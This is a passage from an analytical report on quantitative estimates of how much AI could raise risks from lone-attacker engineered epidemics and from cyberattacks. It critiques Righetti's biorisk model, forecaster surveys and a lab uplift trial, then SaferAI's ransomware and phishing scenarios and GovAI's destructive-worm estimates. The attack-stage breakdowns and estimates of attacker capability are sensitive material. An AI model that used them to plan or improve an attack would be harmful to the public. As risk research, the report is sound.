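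| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Escalation | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

The number of people is one of the better-documented factors. About 435,000 Americans earn a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics each year. Righetti multiplies that by 25 to cover 25 years of graduates, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 23 million, which Righetti rounds to 20 million.

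The chance of success in the laboratory is much less certain. Righetti found only one earlier published estimate, in which 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of making a virus and novices 0% to 5%. Survey answers, after allowing for people who give up, imply about 11% for biologists and 1% for other science graduates. Error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, suggest about 13% for biologists and 0.02% for the other graduates. Righetti's 20% for biologists therefore falls within a sixfold range of estimates, and the 1% for other graduates could easily be ten times too high.

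Righetti estimates escalation by multiplying a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic by a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which becomes "about 20%" in the model. Much of the reasoning rests on private conversations, and Righetti sensibly withholds details that might help an attacker, so this is the hardest factor for outsiders to check. Survey respondents were split on escalation, with many answers near either extreme.

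The estimate of deaths comes from natural epidemics, and a few enormous ones raise the average substantially. Most of the estimates Righetti compares have averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### Working out the baseline

Righetti's detailed tables multiply the first three factors to give the number of people who could make a virus and carry out an attack. Multiplying that number by the rate of intent gives the expected number of attacks.

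| Group | People able to attack | Intent per million a year | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.66% |
| Other science graduates | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.30% |
| Everyone else | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Total | 171,000 | – | about 1% |

With a 20% chance of escalation, the risk of an epidemic is about 0.2% a year, or one every 500 years. Righetti's published figure is 0.15%, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%.

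The difference seems to come from using averages instead of medians. Righetti runs 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every factor from its range. The ranges stretch much further upwards than downwards, so a few very high results pull the average above the median. Similarly, the numbers 1, 2 and 12 have a median of 2 and an average of 5. The figures of 22,000, 100,000 and 49,000 look like averages and add up to 171,000, while the published total of 89,000 looks like a median. Multiplying the main estimates in the first table gives about 97,500 capable people and a 0.15% annual risk, close to both published figures.

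Righetti gives 2,000 expected deaths a year (146 to 35,000), but an annual risk of 0.15% and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic would mean 3,750. The 2,000 appears to be a median, although "expected deaths" normally means an average. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would need the average, which is probably several times higher than 2,000 because the range extends so far upwards.

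One row in Righetti's summary table is also mislabelled. It lists about 67% of biologists and 33% of everyone else as people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make trained biologists worse than everyone else at avoiding detection. The detailed tables give nearly the same numbers, 65% and 26%, as success rates. Treating these numbers as failure rates would also more than double the estimated number of capable people, so the detailed tables are the ones to use.

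### What changes if AI helps

Righetti's main AI scenario has two testable conditions. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. It would also have to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates 7 out of 9 ("satisfactory") on average. In RAND's 2023 exercise, teams with only internet access averaged about 3.5.

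| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success, biologists | 20% | 40% |
| Laboratory success, science graduates | 1% | 11% |
| Laboratory success, everyone else | 0.05% | 1% |
| Intent per million, biologists | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Intent per million, science graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Intent per million, everyone else | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| People able to attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
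| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because nearly all the additional people are other science graduates or members of the general public, who are much less likely than biologists to attempt an attack. Biologists' share of expected attacks falls from about three-quarters in the baseline to about a fifth in the AI scenario, where other science graduates account for about three-fifths.

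The sevenfold increase also depends on Righetti's assumption that AI would double the rate of intent outside the biologists' group. Without that doubling, the annual risk would be about 0.7% instead of 1%. The assumption that success among everyone else rises twentyfold also matters, because that group would account for nearly a fifth of attacks. The proposed trial couldn't test the twentyfold assumption because it would include only science graduates.

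The second condition, better attack plans, has no separate effect on the result. Righetti leaves operational success at 26% for graduates and everyone else, assuming that two effects cancel out. AI would help people plan, but it would also bring less capable people to the planning stage. These effects might not be equal. The model therefore can't show how much more dangerous an AI would be if it helped with planning as well as laboratory work.

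In another scenario, AI or another technology also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and deaths per epidemic to 10 million. The annual risk rises from about 1% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

### Which factors matter most

Righetti attributes much of the uncertainty in the baseline to biologists' intent and the severity of the worst epidemics. The upper end of the interval for biologists' intent is 100 times the lower end. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, so if the estimate of their intent were ten times too high, the baseline would be about three times too high.

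Righetti also varies the figures for science graduates and holds the rest of the model fixed. Raising their laboratory success from 1% to 10% increases expected deaths from 2,000 a year to somewhat under 10,000. Raising their intent to 1 per million, with laboratory success still at 1%, gives a total below 33,000. Raising both gives a total above 100,000. The effect is therefore largest if AI makes an attack both easier and more tempting, and a trial that measures only laboratory success would miss this combined effect.

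The estimate of AI's effect depends heavily on the graduates' rate of intent, which appears to be wrong. Correcting it would lower the rate from 0.03 to 0.005 per million. The baseline would barely change, because graduates contribute little to it, but the annual risk in the AI scenario would fall by about half, to roughly 0.6%, even if the rate for everyone else stayed the same.

### Does the result count as severe harm?

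OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets this definition. It would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life, a figure from the US disaster agency FEMA.

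The figure for deaths clearly reaches the thousands, but Righetti's baseline of 2,000 deaths arguably does too, so by this test harm was already severe without the AI scenario. The financial comparison is weaker because $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions" and represents the value of lives rather than economic damage. Righetti separately estimates lost output at about $570,000 per death, which would add only about $7 billion.

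It is also unclear whether OpenAI's definition applies to a single event or to a yearly average. Under Righetti's definition, any epidemic kills more than 10,000 people, so every one would count as severe harm. The scenario implies about a 1% chance of such an event each year. Whether that is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, which a definition of severe harm can't settle without a probability.

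The UK's National Risk Register is a better fit because it ranks risks by both likelihood and impact. Righetti finds that the AI scenario would move lone-attacker epidemics into a more concerning category. For comparison, Righetti gave reviewers estimates of a 5% annual chance of a pandemic that kills about 100,000 people and a 1% chance of one the size of COVID-19. Righetti argues that the scenario would justify specific safeguards but not an overreaction, since preventing tens of thousands of expected deaths a year must still compete with other public health priorities.

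### What eleven reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, including Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether biological threats are a "phantom menace". The reviewers read a draft and estimated a range for each factor. They then saw the overall estimate their answers implied and could give a different one. Finally, they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own.

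| | Annual risk, baseline | Annual risk, AI scenario | Deaths per year, baseline | Deaths per year, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this supports the model only modestly because the reviewers had already seen Righetti's numbers and reasoning. Their individual answers differed much more, and in several cases one reviewer's entire range for a factor lay above another's. The reviewers' median for the number of capable people in the AI scenario was 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000.

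The experts' medians also look inconsistent, because the annual risk triples in the AI scenario but expected deaths rise by only 40%. With six experts, the median answers to different questions can come from different people, so together they may not describe any one expert's view.

Four of the reviewers commented that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to violence, partly because they tend to be better off, while two thought the opposite. Three did not raise the rate of intent in the AI scenario, and one of them called an increase too speculative. Five doubted that operational success was useful as a separate factor. Some thought AI would have a larger effect than other people expected, while one didn't believe it would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

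### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters whose survey answers Righetti used for intent and laboratory skill also estimated a wider risk, the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They did not see Righetti's estimates. They then revised their own estimates for 13 hypothetical AI test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). The table shows the experts' medians. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

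| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| Same, with protected models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.3% baseline is twice Righetti's, but the two questions differ. The survey included groups, states and, as Righetti points out, laboratory accidents, which raises the estimated risk, while its higher threshold of 100,000 deaths lowers it. The similarity of the two results is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

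The two AI estimates are hard to reconcile. The experts' median was slightly higher for a high VCT score than for half of non-experts being able to make a virus, even though the score shows only that a model can answer troubleshooting questions. Being able to make a virus would mean that attackers had overcome one of the main obstacles. Respondents may have treated the score as a sign of much broader AI progress, since most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

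OpenAI's o3 had already reached the VCT threshold by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would now imply a risk of 1.5% a year. But they were imagining a world in which AI had advanced far faster than they expected, and the test result alone doesn't show that the rest of what they imagined has happened. Forecasters surveyed after o3 passed the threshold gave a median of 0.3%.

In the survey's most optimistic combination of safeguards, AI companies would keep their models closed and guard against attempts to bypass their protections, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought this would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, almost back to the baseline. The estimate reflects their judgement of safeguards that governments and companies would still have to adopt and enforce. Many participants came from biosecurity think tanks and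 AI-biosecurity workshops, and people who work on these policies may be more optimistic about them than other experts.

### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

The closest thing to an update is a second Forecasting Research Institute survey, about Active Site's laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of beginners who would complete the trial's three core tasks.

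| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists' median was furthest from the result, although the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. If specialists generally overestimate beginners, risk models that use their estimates of laboratory success may overstate the risk. The experts in the earlier survey had instead expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Both mistakes are understandable if progress on tests doesn't translate directly into laboratory skill.

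Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. The question covered any human-caused outbreak, including accidents, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate of the annual risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The middle half of the original estimates had run from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so some may have moved closer together by imitation.

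Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose by 0.4 percentage points, to 0.7%. Righetti's model adds 0.9 points for a 10-point gain in laboratory success, compared with the forecasters' 0.4 points for a 20-point gain, so its estimate rises about four times as much per point of gain. The different tasks and the higher threshold for deaths may explain some of the gap. Righetti's assumptions that intent would double and that the general public would also gain skill probably explain some of the rest.

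### Does the trial rule out the AI scenario?

The null result from Hong and colleagues provides no evidence that mid-2025 models had reached Righetti's threshold, but the trial was too small to rule out the 10-point gain the scenario requires.

Active Site's trial also tested something easier than Righetti's threshold. It set separate tasks with a harmless virus. Righetti's proposed trial would give science graduates three months and $100,000 to produce an infectious virus from start to finish, buying many of their own supplies. The comparison group would have AI models from 2023, so the newest models would have to help more than older AI and the internet. A clear benefit in a repeat of Active Site's trial would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't by itself meet the threshold. Amazon's trial tested attack planning, which Active Site's did not, and found no material uplift for biology.

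The trial gives little reason to change the 1% baseline in Righetti's model. The trial's 6.6% success rate without AI is much higher, but Righetti's figure is for a harder task and includes people who give up early.

The forecasters expect slow progress. After learning the result, they predicted a median 7% success rate with AI if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If about 6% still succeeded without AI, the gain in 2030 would be about half of what Righetti's scenario requires. These forecasts could be too low, since AI passed one biology test years before most experts expected. No laboratory trial has tested 2026 models, so it is unknown whether current models meet the scenario's conditions.

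### What the model leaves out

The model covers only lone attackers who deliberately try to start an epidemic, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI that reaches these thresholds. Righetti chose lone attackers because they are among those least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most. Groups and states have more staff and money, and in the earlier assessment by 12 experts, moderately skilled groups already had a 40% to 50% chance of making a virus. AI could at most roughly double that chance, but it could multiply a beginner's many times. Even a small gain for such groups could matter if they were much more willing to attack, and the model doesn't estimate their intent.

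Adding groups and states to the estimate would take more than raising the number of people, because a state may want a weapon to threaten an enemy without using it, and a group may stop after one member objects or the police arrest another. The first Forecasting Research Institute survey covered all these attackers but didn't estimate each type separately, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.3% comes from lone attackers.

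The model also excludes agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax and ricin. According to figures Righetti cites, biological terrorist attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Such attacks would have to happen more than ten times a year and kill more than 100 people each time to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year, and governments would probably respond after the first few. A very large anthrax attack could kill as many people as a pandemic, but Righetti thinks it would probably require industrial production and a well-funded group, so the model's estimates for lone attackers don't apply.

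## Estimates of AI-assisted cyberattack damage

Two research groups have estimated how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. SaferAI modeled nine kinds of attack, and its results suggest that the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of them. GovAI studied one kind, the destructive worm, and concluded that AI capable of giving thousands of hackers top-grade exploits would plausibly add billions of dollars in damage a year. Both estimates depend mostly on judgement, and some of their assumptions are already out of date because the AI models of 2026 are more capable than assumed.

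### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI's general method multiplies actors, attempts, chance of success and harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, then chose nine scenarios with four cybersecurity experts. They counted only economic losses, in dollars per year. The last column shows how the estimated risk changed with the AI of late 2025.

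| Attacker | Target | Attack | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Smaller companies, regional banks | Phishing, then redirecting an invoice payment | Largest rise |
| 1–3 criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft using bought passwords, then extortion | Rise |
| 1–3 criminals | Smaller companies | Phishing to steal passwords for resale | Rise |
| About 10 professionals | Banks, shops, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Rise |
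| About 10 professionals | Small or medium-sized company | Ransomware | Rise |
| About 10 professionals | Large company | Ransomware | Fall |
| State-level team of about 100 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Rise |
| State-level team of about 100 | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Rise |
| State operation of about 1,000 | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage | Fall |

Murray and colleagues favoured common, realistic scenarios and included only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cyberattacks, and the rise in most of them is partly a result of this selection.

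### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated a baseline, the yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI. They used crime statistics, past cases and security companies' reports, and one expert reviewed each baseline.

They then divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. A tactic counts as a stage only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

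P(success) = P(stage 1 | B) × P(stage 2 | stage 1, B) × … × P(last stage | stage before it, B)

The vertical bar means "given", and B is the AI's benchmark score. Each probability therefore applies to attackers who have completed the previous stage and have an AI with that score. Google DeepMind's researchers had instead looked for stages that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and measured how much AI cut the cost of those stages. Murray and colleagues argue in their companion paper that measuring likelihood may work for more kinds of risk than measuring cost.

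To measure the AI's ability, Murray and colleagues considered two dozen hacking benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI to score the answers. They ranked Cybench's tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they combined four rankings made with AI and asked an expert to check part of the result.

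Experts then estimate each factor for attackers whose AI can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. In an earlier pilot, SaferAI linked one benchmark to a single factor in this way. The full study covers all the factors that AI might change substantially.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible yearly losses. Using one expert's answers at a time preserves the relationships between those answers, since an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

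The researchers ran the simulation for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level represents the best published results they had in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. At the "saturated" level, the AI can reliably solve all the tasks. Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The five BountyBench tasks that o3 solved ranked between 3rd and 41st in difficulty out of 47, but the researchers converted this result into an AI that solves only the 14 easiest.

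### A ransomware gang and a small company

In the scenario with the most published detail, a gang of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, copies the company's data and encrypts its files. It then demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. The gang is an "affiliate", meaning it uses a larger criminal group's ransomware and gives that group a share of the proceeds.

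To estimate the number of such gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates worldwide and assumed that 200 were ten-person gangs. They estimated that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range from 1 to 40.

Murray and colleagues estimated that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. An attempt means trying to exploit a flaw in a particular company's system, so scanning for flaws doesn't count. The number of attempts depends heavily on this definition. One source they cite counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which they calculate would be about 160,000 per individual affiliate.

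The table shows the baseline chance of completing each stage.

| Stage | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and preparing tools | 100% | – |
| Breaking in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
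| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of completing all the technical stages and a 1.9% chance of also getting paid. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would complete about 128 attacks a year and collect about 38 ransoms. If each ransom is about $100,000, the average the gangs hope for, the ransoms would total about $3.8 million a year. Victims must also pay to restore their systems, a cost the model estimates separately.

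These baseline figures seem inconsistent. They imply that each gang would collect fewer than four ransoms a year, worth less than $400,000 in total. Yet Murray and colleagues suggest that a gang may need about 12 a year to support itself and stay motivated, and they cite a rough estimate that a ransomware group costs $100,000 a month to run. The baseline may therefore understate attempts, success rates or ransoms. Such an error matters less for the study's main results, which are ratios of risk with AI to risk without it, because it should affect both risks.

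The stages also limit how much AI can raise the chance of success. To save the experts time, the researchers didn't ask about stages with a baseline of 85% or more. If AI made the other five technical stages certain to succeed, the chance of completing an attack would rise about ninefold. Seven in ten victims would still refuse to pay unless AI also made the gang better at extortion.

### What the human experts expected

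Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine considered only the small-company ransomware scenario because the work is demanding. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after an online discussion. Experts who agree to spend weeks on AI risk may also hold different views from those who decline.

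The experts disagreed about how many new gangs AI would create. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate of a ransomware group is getting accepted, not acquiring technical skill. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new gangs could work independently with old ransomware code that anyone can obtain, but victims may not believe threats from an unknown gang. The importance of reputation fits the evidence that criminals still depend on social ties and trusted accomplices.

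Some experts expected AI to allow more attempted attacks by automating the most time-consuming technical work, while others thought a gang might avoid making many more attacks because they would attract attention. The experts expected AI to help little with breaking in if it could solve only the easier benchmark tasks, but to help much more once it could solve harder ones. Getting paid was among the stages they disagreed about most. An AI that writes excellent code may not be a good negotiator, and a company's policy on ransoms may matter more than anything the gang says.

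The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no obvious limit. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for a factor regardless of how capable the AI was.

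### Replacing experts with AI

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked all the resulting values for plausibility.

They tested this approach on the small-company ransomware scenario, which the human experts had also assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the simulated figures for gangs, attempts and ransoms were each half the human figures, the estimated ransom total would be an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

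Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but all five were the same AI model with different instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. They also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier tasks.

### What the nine models suggest

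The results for all nine scenarios come from the simulated experts. Expected losses at the state-of-the-art level were above the baseline in seven scenarios, and losses at the saturated level were higher still. Across the scenarios, neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI.

Phishing by amateurs had the largest estimated increase at the state-of-the-art level. The simulated experts cited AI's ability to research targets and write personalized emails, which is consistent with the phishing experiment in which AI emails did as well as those written by human experts. But neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests this ability, so the estimate relies on what Claude already knew about AI and phishing. It isn't evidence that hacking benchmarks can predict fraud.

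In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, while in others it came mainly from a higher chance of success or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Among the stages of an attack, AI tended to help most with breaking in, running malicious code and the final damaging step, such as encrypting files, though these gains varied widely between scenarios.

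Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, so the researchers could check whether AI would lead attackers to pursue larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For sabotage, the number of attackers grew more for large electricity companies than for regional ones, but the number of successful attacks grew more against regional ones.

### Why the estimated risk sometimes falls

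In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. That is hard to believe, because a spy agency that found AI unhelpful could stop using it.

Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Small reductions in several factors then multiply into a large one. The experts' ranges were also much narrower than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises.

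The average number of gangs in the small-company scenario shows how this can happen. The model uses a standard formula for the average of an uncertain quantity:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If the lowest number of gangs is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI would raise the most likely number to 12 and gives a range from 10 to 14, the average in the model falls to 12, even though the expert predicted more gangs.

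Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but say the results may still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first. However, the same problem lowers the results most in scenarios whose baseline ranges extend furthest upwards. This can distort comparisons between scenarios, so the ranking of the nine is not much safer to use than the exact numbers.

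### How GovAI calculates worm damage

Halstead and Righetti cover one threat in more depth: worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers. For each of five types of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, they multiply their estimate of willingness to attack by an estimate of capability, the chance that an attacker of that type could release such a worm. The result is the yearly chance of an attack by that type. The expected damage is then:

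expected damage = chance that at least one type attacks × damage from an attack

If criminals had a 10% chance of attacking in a given year and states had a 20% chance, the chance that neither attacked would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, leaving a 28% chance of at least one attack. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage would be $2.8 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti make this calculation with and without the new AI ability, and the difference is the marginal risk. They count only the first major worm of the year, because it might prompt companies to improve their security, or it might inspire imitators.

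Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been much worse. After seven hours, a researcher used an accidental "kill switch" in WannaCry to stop it from encrypting new machines, and Russia had designed NotPetya to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. They reject published estimates of $65 billion and $67 billion for two earlier worms because the sources don't explain how the figures were calculated.

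The AI scenario assumes a study finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Survey answers suggest there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain this ability. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards. Under these assumptions, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty.

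The calculation could understate the effect because it treats all attackers of one type as equally capable. In the scenario, only a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can build the exploits. Multiplying that 25% by the authors' 85% for willingness would give a 21% chance of an attack. But if five hackers were willing and each independently had a 25% chance of being able to build the exploits, the chance that at least one could attack would be 76%.

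An exploit is only one part of a worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the rest of WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months to write, and its state-backed developers still made serious mistakes. A hacker who got only the exploit from AI might not finish the worm before most computers had received a fix. An AI that could also write the rest of the worm would largely remove this obstacle.

### What the worm survey found

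Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. They received 21 responses in the first round (July and August 2025) and 17 in the second (December 2025 and January 2026). Only the first round asked for direct estimates of the total risk, so the headline results come from at most 21 people. Eight of the 21 were experts, and only six of those completed the full questionnaire.

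Respondents estimated the risk for 2026 first without further AI progress and then in the AI scenario. In the AI scenario, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high. The median expected damage from all such worms that year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

These figures imply a high baseline. If the expected damage in the AI scenario is $20 billion, a two- to fivefold rise means respondents already expected $4 billion to $10 billion a year without further progress. That is at least ten times the average for WannaCry and NotPetya, which together caused about $11 billion, or about $0.4 billion a year over the 26 years from 1998 to 2023. Respondents may have been allowing for a much worse worm, since a 4% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack would add $4 billion on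 its own.

The survey had other weaknesses. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers. Nobody can score a forecast about a hypothetical AI result that never occurs. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the numbers as rough guides to the scale of the risk.

Even accurate estimates wouldn't determine whether the risk is acceptable. Halstead and Righetti note that SB 53, a California AI safety law, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. These amounts measure the damage an event could do, whereas the worm estimates combine damage with probability. A 10% chance of a $10 billion worm has an expected cost of $1 billion, but if the worm occurred, it would cause the full $10 billion in damage.

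### Comparing the two studies

| | Murray and colleagues | Halstead and Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nine narrowly defined attacks | Destructive worms |
| Measure of AI's ability | Two benchmarks | One hypothetical study of hackers |
| Source of estimates with AI | Simulated experts, plus nine people for one scenario | The authors, plus up to 21 survey respondents |
| Main evidence for the baseline | Crime statistics and past cases | 17 past worms and damage estimates for two |
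| Benefit of AI to defenders | Left out | Left out of the risk calculation |
| Form of the main result | Risk relative to the baseline | Added dollars per year |

The two results can't be added to give a total for cybercrime. Murray and colleagues had to define their nine scenarios narrowly, so together they cover only part of it. For example, the small-company baseline is about 128 completed attacks a year, while one source they cite counted roughly 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first three months of 2025 alone. None of the scenarios involves a worm like NotPetya.

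SaferAI's approach makes estimates easier to update when a new model comes out, because analysts can enter the model's benchmark scores. GovAI's scenario starts from what hackers can do with AI's help, which is closer to a real attack than benchmark scores are. But testing whether a model gives hackers that ability would require many professional hackers to spend three months trying to build dangerous exploits.

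Both estimates of AI's effect are probably too high because they leave out defenders. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Halstead and Righetti think AI's overall effect on attack and defence is uncertain and likely to change over time. If AI helps software makers find and fix flaws first, attackers who can build an exploit may have fewer computers to use it on. Software makers were already issuing fixes at record rates by September 2026.

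Neither study uses counts of AI-assisted attacks to estimate AI's effect, and the existing counts are too incomplete to test either study's results. Ransomware is common enough that researchers could eventually test SaferAI's estimates if investigators recorded the gang's size, how it got in and what AI it used. Worms are too rare for a quick test. Even if the yearly chance of a major worm were 20%, the chance of seeing none in five years would be about one in three.

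### How far AI has moved since

SaferAI's "state of the art" level is now well out of date. It represents an AI that solves about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench, while models released in 2026 have taken over entire simulated company networks. Murray and colleagues suspected in 2025 that their BountyBench figure was too low, because the published results didn't include newer models. The "saturated" level probably describes today's best models better, but the human experts were least certain about it. It is also the highest level the method can reach with these benchmarks, because once a model solves the hardest task, further improvements don't change the estimate.

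According to Halstead and Righetti, leading models at the time of the worm study's survey were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Claude Mythos Preview changed that in 2026. Halstead and Righetti didn't think the study's AI scenario had come about when they published, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available.

That may have changed. The UK AI Security Institute found in July that the best downloadable models trailed the leading ones by four to seven months. If that gap has held, a downloadable model with the abilities Mythos Preview showed in April would have arrived by about November. But the institute's tests cover hacking in general, so a model could match Mythos Preview on them without being as good at building elite exploits.

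## How safeguards and access to models change the estimates

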